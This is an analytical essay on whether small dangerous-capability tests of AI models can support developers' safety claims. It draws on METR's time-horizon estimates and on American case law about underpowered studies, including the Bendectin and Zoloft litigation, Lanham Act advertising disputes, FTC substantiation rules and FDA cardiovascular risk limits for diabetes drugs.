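METR did not overclaim here, because it published the intervals and warned readers when the suite became unreliable. A developer who quoted METR's 12-hour estimate and announced that Opus 4.6 was below a 40-hour threshold would be claiming something METR had not. Critics should therefore criticize the developer's conclusion, even if the test came from a respected outside body.

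When the interval spans the threshold, what happens next depends on the policy's wording. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, an inconclusive estimate would have triggered stronger safeguards. If a policy requires safeguards only once a model "has reached" the threshold, an imprecise test can delay them indefinitely.

The number of tasks alone does not show whether a suite is adequate, because the same suite can work well for one model and poorly for a stronger one. The expanded suite gave a spread of 3.3 for Sonnet 3.7 but 12.5 for Opus 4.6. A developer therefore cannot defend a test by showing that it worked well for an earlier, weaker model. The developer can foresee the problem if its previous model already passed most of the long tasks. Since May 2026, METR's public notice has also made it hard for anyone relying on that suite to claim they did not know about the problem.

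A developer might argue instead that a new model is no more capable than an older one, as the EU's Code of Practice allows in some cases. METR says its error bars for comparisons between models are somewhat smaller, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Under Miller's formula for paired scores, if two models' scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the difference. On a 100-question benchmark, that reduces the margin of error on the difference from ±14 points to about ±10.

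A threshold in hours also means little unless the policy names the task suite. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours when METR changed the tasks, so a three-hour threshold would have fallen between the two estimates.

The policy should also name the success rate. If someone can easily retry a dangerous task, a 10% success rate may matter more than a 50% one. METR's curve puts Opus 4.6's 10% horizon at more than 400 hours, but that figure is an extrapolation because none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, adds that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, which METR's curve doesn't account for. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number for ruling out a 1% failure rate.

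A developer with too few long tasks can best defend itself by pointing out that such tasks take a long time to build. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes three working weeks of paid labor, and the task may be too easy for the next model. METR's November revision moved partly to work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America reports that in one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A developer could cite that result as evidence that models still lack research judgment, but would also have to report the number of designs.

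## American courts on studies too small to find an effect

No American court appears to have ruled on whether a dangerous capability test was too small, but judges have heard the same argument about drugs and employers for decades. The longest dispute concerned Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that Merrell Dow sold from 1956 to 1983. Families claimed in more than 1,000 lawsuits that it had caused birth defects. The company pointed out that no published study had found a statistically significant link between the drug and limb defects, and the families answered that the studies were too small to find one.

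Merrell Dow was in much the same position as a developer with a clean test result. The families suing it made the argument that a critic of such a test would make, and they usually lost. In *Turpin v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1992), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found only one reported case in which a ruling that Bendectin caused a birth defect had survived. But the families had to prove an injury, which a critic of a test may not have to do.

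### What the Bendectin studies could detect

Limb defects occur in fewer than one in 1,000 births, so even a large study includes few of them. The Sixth Circuit described a Boston study of 50,282 mothers, of whom only 1,169 had taken Bendectin in the first four months of pregnancy. The researchers did not report limb defects separately, but they could have expected about 1.2 cases among the 1,169 if the drug was harmless and about 2.3 if it doubled the risk.

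If the normal rate is exactly one in 1,000 and the test is one-sided at the 5% level, the result is significant only with four or more cases. A drug that doubled the risk would produce that many 21% of the time. For 80% power, the researchers would have needed about 9,000 mothers who had taken the drug.

Researchers can get more information from fewer people if they start with affected children and ask what their mothers took. A team in Sydney did this with 155 children who had limb defects and 274 who did not. For several studies, the table gives the relative risk, which is the rate of defects among children whose mothers took Bendectin divided by the rate among other children. A relative risk of 1 means no difference.

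| Study | Children with limb defects | Relative risk | 95% interval | Excludes a doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puget Sound, first data set | 6 | 1.4 | 0.26–7.71 | No |
| Puget Sound, both data sets | 14 | 0.9 | 0.29–2.98 | No |
| Atlanta | 129 | 1.18 | 0.65–2.13 | No |
| Sydney | 155 | 1.1 | 0.8–1.5 | Yes |

The courts had a legal reason to ask about a doubling of risk. In *DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1990), the Third Circuit said that a family relying on such statistics alone would need a relative risk above 2 if New Jersey applied the usual civil standard of "more probable than not". If the relative risk is R and the drug only adds cases, it caused (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed children, which is more than half only when R is above 2.

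So the families were right that the Puget Sound studies were too small to exclude a doubling, narrowly right about Atlanta, and wrong about Sydney. Both sides could do this calculation because the law had set the threshold at a doubling. A court examining an AI test would often have to decide first how large an effect the test should be able to exclude.

### Brock, DeLuca and Turpin

A Texas jury awarded Rachel Brock's family $550,000. The family's main statistical evidence was a new analysis of the records of about 50,000 pregnancies. It counted only limb defects and found a relative risk of 1.49, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 3. In *Brock v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1989), the Fifth Circuit called this result inconclusive because the interval included 1, and reversed the verdict. The court first faulted the family for not presenting "conclusive" proof. Later that year,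 in response to a petition for rehearing, it changed "conclusive" to "statistically significant".

The new wording makes low power an advantage for the manufacturer. If a drug doubles the risk and a study has 21% power to detect a doubling, there is a 79% chance that the study will not produce the significant result an injured child's family needs. The interval in Brock was also compatible with a tripling of the risk, so the analysis was not evidence that Bendectin was safe, but Merrell Dow did not have to prove safety.

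The Fifth Circuit also misunderstood confidence intervals, which allow only for chance. It noted that a mother whose child was born with a defect may recall her medicines better than other mothers do, and that other causes, such as smoking, may be unevenly spread between the groups. It then wrote that it need not resolve these problems because the intervals allow for them. A developer would make the same mistake by treating an upper bound on a model's success rate as if it also allowed for weak elicitation.

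The judges wanted a strict rule because they feared that inconsistent jury verdicts would discourage companies from developing new drugs. Six other judges on their court dissented when it refused to rehear the case, according to the Third Circuit, which took a different approach the following year.

In DeLuca, a trial judge had excluded the family's expert, Alan Done, largely because other courts had rejected similar testimony. The Third Circuit reversed, explaining that a strict limit on false positives allows more false negatives. It cited an estimate that, in one setting, a 5% risk of a false positive had come with a 50% risk of a false negative. That estimate does not apply generally, because power is about 50% when the true effect equals the smallest difference that would be significant, and higher for larger effects or larger studies.

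The court described the underlying question as "what risk of what type of error the judicial system is willing to tolerate". It left open whether an expert needs results significant at the 5% level, but it warned that significance is only part of reliability. A badly designed study that is significant at the 1% level may be less reliable than a well-designed one that is significant only at the 10% level.

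*DeLuca* is therefore useful to a critic, but the family still lost. In *DeLuca by DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held a five-day hearing and again excluded Done's testimony, this time because the work behind it was poor. Done had listed a relative risk of 8.8 with an interval from 2.0 to 3.9, which is impossible because an estimate must lie inside its own interval. Done had also left out some large studies that found no link and given studies with a single exposed case as much weight as much larger ones. The Third Circuit affirmed in *DeLuca by DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals Inc.* (1993).

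The District Court objected to Done's use of the word "inconclusive" for every study whose interval included 1. It conceded that the word was technically accurate but thought a layperson might take it to mean that the study supported no conclusion. The objection is fair for the Sydney study, which excluded a relative risk above 1.5, but much weaker for the first Puget Sound data set, which could not exclude a sevenfold increase.

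The judge relied instead on a defense expert's pooled estimate from several studies, an odds ratio of 1.08 for limb defects, which for rare conditions is close to a relative risk. The judge took this to show that there was no association, but the opinion gives no interval for the estimate. The interval probably excluded a doubling of risk, since the Sydney study's interval alone did, but a reader cannot calculate what else it excluded.

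Turpin comes closest to the argument about AI tests. Betty Turpin's family argued that the company's 35 studies were too small to prove Bendectin harmless. The Sixth Circuit largely agreed. It explained statistical power in a footnote, wrote that the company's claim "overstates the persuasive power of these statistical studies", and accepted that Bendectin might cause birth defects the studies had not detected.

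The family lost anyway. Their own evidence came mainly from animal experiments, and all but one of their experts testified only that Bendectin could cause such defects, not that it probably had. The court dismissed the remaining expert's conclusion as personal opinion. The flaws in the company's studies were not enough, because the family had to show that the drug more probably than not caused this child's injury.

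The family also argued that requiring 95% confidence demands far more certainty than the standard of proof in a civil case, which is slightly over 50%. The court correctly answered that the two figures measure different things. Kaye and Stern reject a related proposal that courts choose a significance cutoff that makes false positives and false negatives equally likely. Neither error rate is the probability that the drug is harmful.

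Even a court that examines statistics closely may miss simple points. One study in Turpin looked at 58 kinds of birth defect and found statistically significant increases in three. Its researchers wrote that chance alone would produce about that number, and the Sixth Circuit complained that they had not explained how they knew. At the 5% significance level, the expected number of false positives is 58 × 0.05, or 2.9. A critic of an AI test should therefore set out even simple calculations in full.

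### The expert in the Zoloft case

The Third Circuit took a clearer position on power in *In re Zoloft* (2017), which involved 315 claims that Pfizer's antidepressant Zoloft caused heart defects in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. The court declined to require statistical significance, writing that studies may fail to produce significant findings even when a causal link exists, because of problems such as "insufficient power". Its definition of power matches the one in Kaye and Stern's chapter word for word.

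The families lost this case too, because of how their statistician, Nicholas Jewell, had applied these ideas. Jewell argued that several positive results could support a causal link even if none was significant, which can be true. A standard method multiplies the p-values from separate studies and calculates how often chance would produce a product that small. Five independent studies, each with a one-sided p-value of 0.15, give a combined p-value of about 0.04. But Jewell only illustrated this kind of calculation and did not apply it to the Zoloft studies.

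The Third Circuit also found that Jewell had treated favorable and unfavorable results differently. When a study suggested that Zoloft lowered the risk, Jewell stressed that the result was not significant, but did not do so when a study suggested a higher risk. Jewell also failed to deal adequately with the largest relevant study, which included almost all the data from three earlier ones with significant findings. That study found no significant link, with odds ratios of 1.05 and 1.13.

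The court wrote that a null result from a low-powered study does not necessarily undermine a significant result from a higher-powered one. An expert who favors the smaller studies over the larger one has to explain why, and Jewell had not. Similarly, a critic who attacks a developer's five-attempt test must address any larger test the developer ran.

### Small samples in discrimination cases

In employment and appointment cases, the defendant is usually the one who objects to a small sample. In *Mayor of Philadelphia v. Educational Equality League* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a claim that the city's mayor had discriminated against Black candidates for a 13-member panel that nominated people to the school board. The Court agreed with the trial judge that 13 people were too small a sample, and it reversed an appeals court ruling that had favored the challengers. Comparing the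 panel with the city's population was also doubtful, because nine of the seats had to go to the heads of citywide organizations.

Suppose a third of eligible candidates belong to a group. If the mayor ignores group membership, a panel of 13 will include at most one member of the group about 4% of the time, so a result that low would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If the mayor instead halved the chance of each seat going to a member of the group, a result that low would occur only 34% of the time. A test based on one panel would therefore miss that discrimination about two times in three.

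A larger sample may already exist. The U.S. Supreme Court said that Mayor Tate, whom the challengers had accused, appointed four panels. In the same example, combining their 52 seats raises the power to about 85%, if the appointments were independent and the mayor's practice did not change. A critic of a developer's test should likewise look for earlier tests of the same model before calling the evidence too thin, because the developer will look for them too.

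Kaye and Stern write that courts often decide whether a sample is large enough by comparing it with those in earlier cases. They cite *Timmerman v. U.S. Bank*, a 2007 decision in which the Tenth Circuit ruled for the employer. They object that the reliability of a result does not depend on sample size alone. For example, if a company dismisses all five of its older workers and none of its five younger ones, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.008, even though the sample is only ten people.

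A small sample can prove a large difference, just as a single successful attack can prove that a model is capable of that attack, but a small sample can rarely rule out a large difference. When courts discount small samples without distinguishing between these two uses, the party with the burden of proof loses, which in a discrimination case is normally the worker.

In the fourth edition of the judges' manual, published in December 2025, Kaye and Stern give three reasons for caution with small samples: the assumptions behind the analysis are hard to check, approximations based on the normal curve generally fail, and the results may be unreliable, with wide confidence intervals and low power. When an AI model fails every attempt in a test, the exact binomial bound avoids the need for a normal approximation. The assumptions are still hard to check, because five failures give little evidence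 of whether the attempts were independent.

The manual also suggests that a confidence interval may help a court more than a significance test, since an effect that is "not significant" can still be large. Judges do not have to follow the manual, but a critic could cite it to answer a developer who says sample size is too technical for a court.

Kaye and Stern also mention *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), in which an expert found that layoffs had significantly affected older workers in three of five overlapping age groups. The Third Circuit held that the rules of evidence did not require the expert to use a particular conservative correction for multiple comparisons. The case bears on the dispute over OpenAI's 2024 trial, where such a correction made an effect non-significant. A critic who leaves out the correction may therefore still be able to testify, though the developer can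 argue that the testimony deserves less weight.

### How much reassurance a weak null result provides

The usual summary of these cases is that low power removes the reassurance from a null result but does not prove harm. The first part is slightly too strong. Suppose that harm of a stated size and no harm seemed equally likely before a study, that the test has a 5% false positive rate, and that the study finds nothing significant.

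| Power to detect the harm | Probability of no harm after the null result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 95% |

With 20% power, the null result raises the probability of no harm from 50% to 54%, which is only slight reassurance. A null result cannot raise the probability of harm unless the study's power is below its false positive rate. Proving that a study was weak therefore leaves a court almost where it was before the study, and a plaintiff who must prove harm still needs other evidence.

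Small studies can also provide stronger evidence together than alone. If ten independent studies each have 21% power and all find nothing, that outcome is about six times as likely with no harm as with harm. This is a good answer to anyone who criticizes 35 Bendectin studies one by one. It is less useful to a developer whose ten small tests all relied on the same weak elicitation, because they could all have missed the capability for the same reason.

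Even in a high-powered study, a non-significant result does not necessarily favor the conclusion that there is no effect, as the epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2012) points out. Suppose a study has 90% power to detect a doubling of risk in a two-sided test, and researchers observe a relative risk of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.99 to 2.28, so the result just misses significance. Yet the observed value is about 2.4 times as likely if the true relative risk is 2 as if it is 1.

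This matters for uplift trials, where a developer could report adequate power and no significant difference even though the data pointed toward a real effect. It matters much less for a hacking test with no successes, because that result is always more likely under a lower success rate than a higher one.

Greenland's argument helps plaintiffs, as did the work of another epidemiologist, Kenneth Rothman, whose methods Done claimed to follow in *DeLuca*. Rothman and colleagues later filed a brief in *Daubert*, the Bendectin case in which the Supreme Court set the modern federal standard for expert evidence. Schachtman Law's *Then time will tell just who fell*, by a defense-side lawyer, praises Rothman's contributions to epidemiology but accuses the brief's signatories of making the same kind of blanket statements about statistical significance that they condemned in the lower courts. According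 to the post, most medical journals still require either p-values or confidence intervals.

The defense side is right that courts need some protection against experts who find a pattern in random variation, and the Zoloft case shows why. But confidence intervals provide much of that protection without treating every non-significant result as proof of safety. Using them also avoids calculating power from a study's observed results, a practice that Hoenig and Heisey (2001) consider flawed. For most of the Bendectin studies, a judge could simply have asked whether the interval excluded a relative risk of 2.

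### Claims about the test instead of the injury

The Turpin family had to persuade the court both that the company's studies did not establish safety and that Bendectin probably caused the child's injury. They largely succeeded on the first point but failed on the second. A critic who alleges that a developer had no adequate basis for calling a model safe may need to prove only the equivalent of the first point, because the dispute is about what the test could show.

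Five failed attempts cannot rule out a 10% success rate, so a developer who tells a regulator that they do is wrong, whatever the model's true rate is. Evidence that the model has the capability would only make the case more serious.

The families in the Bendectin and Zoloft cases sought compensation for injuries. Nobody asked the courts to penalize a manufacturer for running too small a study or overstating what it showed, so the courts did not decide that kind of claim.

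The Supreme Court has come closer to the question in a securities fraud suit that investors brought against Matrixx, which made the cold remedy Zicam. Zicam caused some users to lose their sense of smell, according to Courthouse News. In 2003, researchers told Matrixx that they were publishing work on the side effect, while the company was telling the public that it had "very strong momentum". Matrixx argued that it had no duty to disclose reports of the side effect unless they showed a statistically significant number of cases.

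In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that reports of a drug's adverse effects can be material to investors only if they show a statistically significant risk. It held that whether such reports are material "cannot be reduced to a bright-line rule". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Court, added that medical experts can have a reliable basis for inferring a causal link without statistically significant data.

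Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* stresses that the Court was deciding what a reasonable investor would have wanted to know, not whether Zicam damaged anyone's sense of smell. Matrixx is therefore a poor precedent for a plaintiff who has to prove an injury, but a useful one for a critic of a developer's statements, because a company can mislead people about a risk even if nobody has proved that its product causes the harm.

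The case still differs from a dispute about a small AI test, because Matrixx had kept quiet about warning signs, whereas the developer would have claimed too much from a lack of them. The Court did not discuss statistical power and decided only that the investors' allegations were sufficient for the case to continue. It also said that reasonable investors would often not consider reports of side effects material. A critic would have to show that the number of attempts mattered to the people who relied on the developer's safety claim.

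Proof that a test was too weak may be enough for a claim under Europe's AI Act, but a critic in California or New York must also show a broken promise or a misleading statement. In the United States, the law on claims that tests prove something is most developed in advertising. If someone sues because a criminal used a model to cause damage, causation is again at issue, and showing that the developer's test was too small will not settle it.

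A critic who challenges only the test still has to prove the threshold rate, the number of attempts and how much the developer relied on the result. If a system card omits the number of attempts, the critic has too little data, and in the American cases the party with too little data has usually lost.

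## Advertising cases on what tests prove

In American false-advertising cases, "our product is better" and "tests prove our product is better" are different claims. A company that challenges the first has to prove that the product is not better, while a company that challenges the second only has to show that the tests do not prove it, even if nobody knows which product is better.

This rule developed under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue over false or misleading statements in "commercial advertising or promotion". A business can win by showing that an advertisement is literally false. If it is literally true but misleading, the business normally needs a survey or other evidence of how consumers understood it.

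Judge Walker (1992), in *Castrol, Inc. v. Quaker State Corporation*, explained the rule with an earlier dispute about painkillers. Bristol-Myers first told trade professionals that clinical studies had shown its product worked better than McNeil's. It later claimed superiority on television without mentioning studies. McNeil could defeat the first claim by showing that the studies did not establish it, but to defeat the second, McNeil needed scientific proof that the claim was false.

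### Faster oil and engine wear

In a 1991 television commercial, Quaker State claimed that "tests prove" its 10W-30 motor oil protects engines better at start-up than any other leading 10W-30 oil. Technicians at Rohm and Haas, which made an additive in the oil, had run the tests in 1987, comparing Quaker State's oil with a generic one. They timed how long each oil took to reach distant engine parts and measured the metal debris in the oil afterward, which indicates wear.

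Quaker State's oil arrived up to 100 seconds sooner, but after 64 starts the technicians found "no significant difference" in debris. They ran more starts after burning off the oil left in the engine and got the same result. In 1991 Rohm and Haas measured only how soon the oil arrived. In a Chrysler engine at −20°F, Quaker State's oil took 345 seconds, and four competing oils took 430 to 510.

Quaker State therefore had to argue that faster-flowing oil protects engines better. Castrol's experts testified that oil left from the previous run protects the engine until the new oil arrives, so the extra speed makes no difference. The trial judge believed them and banned the commercial until trial, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed.

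The appeals court said that a challenger can win by showing that the tests were not reliable enough to support the advertised conclusion. But if even reliable tests would not establish the claim, they are irrelevant, and the court need not consider how well they were run. Quaker State lost on this second ground because it had claimed protection and its tests showed only speed.

A critic could say the same of five failed hacking attempts, since even a perfectly run test of that size cannot rule out a 10% success rate. The critic would then not have to argue about whether a larger test was feasible. The developer could reply that five attempts at least measure the right thing, and that sample size is a question of reliability. The *Quaker State* opinion does not settle the point.

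The decision also helps a critic who lacks data. The advertiser must identify the tests it relies on before the challenger has to prove that they do not establish the claim. A developer defending an "our tests show" claim in such a case could not keep the tests secret.

One part of the ruling favors developers. The trial judge had also barred Quaker State from claiming better protection in ads that didn't mention tests, and that ban required proof that the oil was not better. The Second Circuit accepted the 1987 tests as that proof. The tests were weak statistical evidence for this, because Quaker State's oil had done "marginally better" in them and the opinion gives no confidence interval to show how large an advantage they could rule out. Castrol's evidence about leftover oil supported the same conclusion much better.

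### A claim that cites no tests

Castrol faced the heavier burden of proof in *Castrol Inc. v. Pennzoil Company*, which Judge Rosenn (1993) decided for the Third Circuit. Pennzoil had advertised that its oil "outperforms any leading motor oil against viscosity breakdown", the loss of thickness under heat and stress. The advertising did not mention tests, so Castrol had to prove the claim itself false.

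Castrol did so with its own evidence. Both companies' oils passed one standard industry test, but two of Pennzoil's failed a more demanding one that all of Castrol's passed. A road test with only three cars for each oil also favored Castrol. Pennzoil relied on a test that measured the percentage of thickness lost, but the court held that this test did not measure viscosity breakdown.

Castrol could buy Pennzoil's oil and test it, but a critic of an AI developer may not have access to an unreleased model, or to a released model without its safeguards, and so may be unable to prove that the model exceeds a threshold. The difference between the two burdens therefore matters more for AI than for motor oil.

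Judge Jane Roth, dissenting, accepted that the reliability rule may be logical for "tests prove" claims, because such claims lead consumers to expect supporting tests. For other claims, Roth would have required only "some credible substantiation" from the advertiser, after which the challenger would have to show that consumers were misled. The majority answered that an untrue claim is literally false whatever the advertiser's basis for it, and that Pennzoil's test would have failed Roth's standard too.

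Roth also objected that the trial judge had ignored a survey of 170 consumers, none of whom took one particular advertisement to mean that other oils carried a higher risk of engine failure. If the survey was a random sample and asked the right questions, this result excludes, at 95% confidence, the possibility that more than about 1.7% of consumers read the advertisement that way, so the judge should have addressed it. Roth warned that if such suits were too easy to win, they would deter truthful advertising and let large companies suppress small competitors. Developers could similarly argue that easy liability would discourage them from publishing test results.

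### Equal lotions and small tests

The advertising case closest to an AI test that finds no dangerous capability is about hand lotion. In 1983 Procter & Gamble advertised that clinical tests proved its New Wondra better for dry skin than any leading lotion. Chesebrough-Pond's advertised that "no leading lotion beats" its Vaseline Intensive Care. Each company sued to stop the other's advertisements. In *Procter & Gamble Co. v. Chesebrough-Pond's Inc.* (1984), the trial judge, Goettel, observed that at least one of the claims had to be wrong.

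Chesebrough was already claiming that its lotion was as good as its competitors when New Wondra appeared, and it kept advertising while it compared the two lotions. Its tests on 28, 11 and 73 people found no significant difference. In the largest test, ski instructors and other employees of a Vermont ski lodge used a different lotion on each hand for ten days, and a dermatologist graded their skin. Goettel wrote that the two smaller tests "were probably not of sufficient size to detect any such differences".

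If everyone in all three tests had used both lotions, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power would have been about 0.9 standard deviations with 11 people, 0.55 with 28 and 0.33 with 73. The standard deviation is that of the difference between a person's two hands, measured across people.

The largest test could have found a modest difference, but its design may have hidden one. Participants could mix the lotions, because they applied each with the opposite hand, or forget which lotion belonged on which hand. If such mistakes halved the measured difference, Chesebrough would have needed four times as many people for the same power. Weak elicitation similarly reduces the measured difference in a dangerous capability test.

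Goettel refused to stop either company's advertisements. Judge Mansfield (1984) affirmed that decision for the Second Circuit in *Procter & Gamble Company v. Chesebrough-Pond's Inc*. Chesebrough's advertisements did not cite tests, so Procter & Gamble needed evidence, "regardless of the weaknesses of the tests", that the lotions were not equal, and it did not have enough.

Procter & Gamble had cited tests, so Chesebrough only had to show that they could not support the claim with "reasonable certainty". It failed as well. The tests had flaws, including one that showed a significant advantage only among people with rough skin, but the trial judge did not consider them worthless. Mansfield listed what a court should consider:

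- the state of the art in testing
- whether better procedures existed and were feasible
- the testers' skill and objectivity
- the accuracy of their reports
- the results of other relevant tests

Sample size is not on the list, but the opinion does mention the inadequate number of subjects among the weaknesses of Chesebrough's tests.

The court did not hold that the null results established equality, though a developer could cite this case to show that a company may keep claiming equality even when some of the tests behind the claim are too small. Goettel had noted that Chesebrough's tests supported only a "lesser claim" than superiority. But a test can support even a claim of equality only by ruling out any difference large enough to matter, which the two small tests probably could not do. If Chesebrough had advertised that "tests prove no lotion beats ours", Procter & Gamble could have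 used Goettel's finding about sample size against it.

### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, which Chesebrough's order of events would have violated. Favorable tests done later do not meet this requirement. The amount of evidence required depends partly on the harm if the claim is false and the cost of getting better evidence. An advertiser that says it has a particular kind of evidence must actually have it.

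This rule is more useful than the Lanham Act's to a critic of a small AI test. The FTC can show that a company lacked adequate evidence for a claim without proving the claim false, so a developer could break the rule even if nobody ever found the capability.

The quality and number of studies mattered in the D.C. Circuit's *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a case about a seller of pomegranate juice and supplements. According to Quimbee's *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*, POM sponsored three studies on heart disease and promoted the favorable results of one without mentioning contrary findings in the other two. A developer that published one reassuring test and left out two worrying ones would invite the same objection.

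In 2013 the FTC barred POM from claiming that its products treat or prevent disease unless it had at least two randomized controlled trials with statistically significant results (Mondaq). The appeals court upheld most of the order but reduced the requirement to one trial, finding that the FTC had not justified a blanket two-trial rule under the First Amendment (*POM Wonderful LLC v. FTC*, 2015, Justia). The court warned that such a rule could deny consumers "useful, truthful information" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2015).

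Requiring a second trial makes a true claim harder to support. If a product works and each trial has 80% power, one trial will support the claim 80% of the time, but two independent trials will both support it only 64% of the time. A second trial also makes a false claim much less likely to pass, so the best number of trials depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A developer could cite *POM* against a rule that required the same number of attempts in every test, but the case would be much less useful to a developer whose test could not support its claim at all.

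### Two sentences a developer might publish

Suppose a developer runs 40 independent attempts and all fail. A competitor suing under the Lanham Act would have to prove different things depending on which of these sentences the developer had published.

| Published sentence | What the competitor must show |
|---|---|
| "Our tests show the model is below the threshold." | The tests do not establish this with reasonable certainty |
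| "The model is below the threshold." | The model is at or above the threshold |
| "We saw no success in 40 runs." | The count is wrong, or the sentence conveys something false |

After 40 clean attempts, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 7.2% at 95% confidence. If the threshold is a 10% success rate, the first sentence is well supported under the conditions of the test. If the threshold is 5%, a model exactly at the threshold would fail all 40 attempts about 13% of the time, and the developer would need 59 clean attempts to exclude that rate at the same confidence level. The developer could argue that 40 attempts give reasonable certainty, because the Second Circuit's opinions attach no percentage to that phrase.

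Removing the words "our tests show" may not help the developer, because the rule in *Quaker State* also covers advertisements that imply test support. A statement at the end of a chapter of test results probably implies it. The FTC would expect evidence for the statement with or without those words.

"We saw no success in 40 runs" is the safest sentence, because it is true whatever the model can do. But courts can find a literally true statement false "by necessary implication". In one example from the *Pennzoil* opinions, a maker of food processors advertised that France's 21 three-star restaurants had chosen its professional model over Cuisinart's by 21 to 0, when Cuisinart did not make a professional model. A score of 0 out of 40 is similarly uninformative if the developer set a computing limit too low for any attempt to succeed.

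In the other case, a company advertised a pregnancy test with results in "as fast as 10 minutes". A positive result could be conclusive in 10 minutes, but a negative result took at least 30. A developer would make a similar mistake by presenting a test long enough to find a capability as if it were also long enough to rule one out.

Unrealistic conditions can undermine even a unanimous result. In a 2012 case over cat litter, described in Keller and Heckman's *The Not-So-Sweet Smell of Unsuccessful Testing*, 11 trained panelists smelled sealed jars of cat waste on four occasions, for 44 samplings. They reported no smell from the jars treated with carbon. The court stopped the advertisement, partly because it found such uniform results implausible and partly because, in practice, "cats do not seal their waste". The jars also contained no cat litter, and a larger panel would not have fixed any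 of these problems.

### Whether these rules reach a safety report

A developer's best defense under the Lanham Act is that a safety report is not advertising. The developer may write a system card to inform researchers or satisfy a regulator, and its readers may not be deciding what to buy. But a claim made to a technical audience can still be advertising, since Bristol-Myers made its claim about clinical studies to trade professionals. The defense is much weaker if the developer repeats the report's conclusion on a product page or in a sales presentation.

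The court in the lotion case came close to having to answer this question. Chesebrough asked for an order to stop Procter & Gamble from using a research article in its advertising. Procter & Gamble promised not to distribute the article until the judge had ruled on the advertisements, so the court did not have to decide whether to grant the order.

The Lanham Act also protects commercial interests, so a nonprofit or a worried member of the public normally could not sue under it. A rival developer could, but might hesitate if its own tests were just as small. The FTC can act without a commercial interest of its own, and its authority over deceptive practices extends beyond advertisements. California's separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to advertising either, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, whereas good faith is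 no defense under the Lanham Act.

A developer could also argue that "below the threshold" is an opinion. In *Pennzoil*, the Third Circuit distinguished vague praise, which is lawful, from specific, measurable claims. "Our safest model yet" is probably vague praise. A claim that a model is below a 10% success rate is measurable, but a claim that it is below a threshold defined without a rate falls somewhere between the two.

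A developer can better answer the charge of overclaiming by stating its uncertainty. It could write: "All 40 attempts failed. Under these conditions, this result excludes success rates above about 7% at 95% confidence, but does not exclude our 5% threshold." A critic could still attack the elicitation or the decision to release the model, but not the statistical claim. Procter & Gamble similarly limited its claim to "rough, dry skin" after its second test showed a significant advantage only in that group.

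In a 1985 cigarette case that Roth cites, the D.C. Circuit let a company advertise tar measurements from a different testing system if the advertisement included "sufficient data to avoid deceptiveness". For an AI test, that would mean disclosing at least the number of attempts, the limit on each attempt and the upper bound. A confident headline with those figures in an appendix would be harder to defend, because many readers would see only the headline.

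### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

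The request for marketing materials would fit an inquiry into whether the companies misled people about safety, but the FTC has not publicly said that this is its theory. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the first news reports described no specific conduct under examination and that the agency also planned to request information from METR. Nothing public indicates that the FTC is asking whether dangerous capability tests had enough attempts, tasks or participants.

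## Diabetes drugs and the risk a trial must exclude

None of the three AI testing laws states how much risk a test must exclude. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set such a limit for type 2 diabetes drugs in December 2008, when it asked for trials large enough to exclude a specified increase in heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. The next year it declined to approve a drug because the trials had produced too little data on those events.

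### Rosiglitazone and the two limits

The FDA approves diabetes drugs for lowering blood sugar, which helps protect the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But most people with diabetes die of heart disease or stroke, and a drug could lower blood sugar while harming the heart.

In 2007, researchers pooled 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high with the drug as without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98. The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 1.64 times as high, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74. The results were compatible with anything from almost no added risk of a heart attack to nearly twice the risk. The 42 trials together recorded only 158 heart attacks, an average of fewer than four per trial.

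A background paper by the FDA (2018) lists muraglitazar as a concern alongside rosiglitazone. In pooled trials, users of muraglitazar, an experimental drug, had 2.23 times the rate of death, heart attack or stroke. In July 2008 the agency asked its advisory committee what to do, and most members considered it reasonable to require an upper limit on relative risk between 1.2 and 1.4.

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits for the upper end of the 95% interval for relative risk. Before applying for approval, a company should show that the upper end was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company would generally have to show in a trial after approval that the upper end was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, a further trial might not be necessary.

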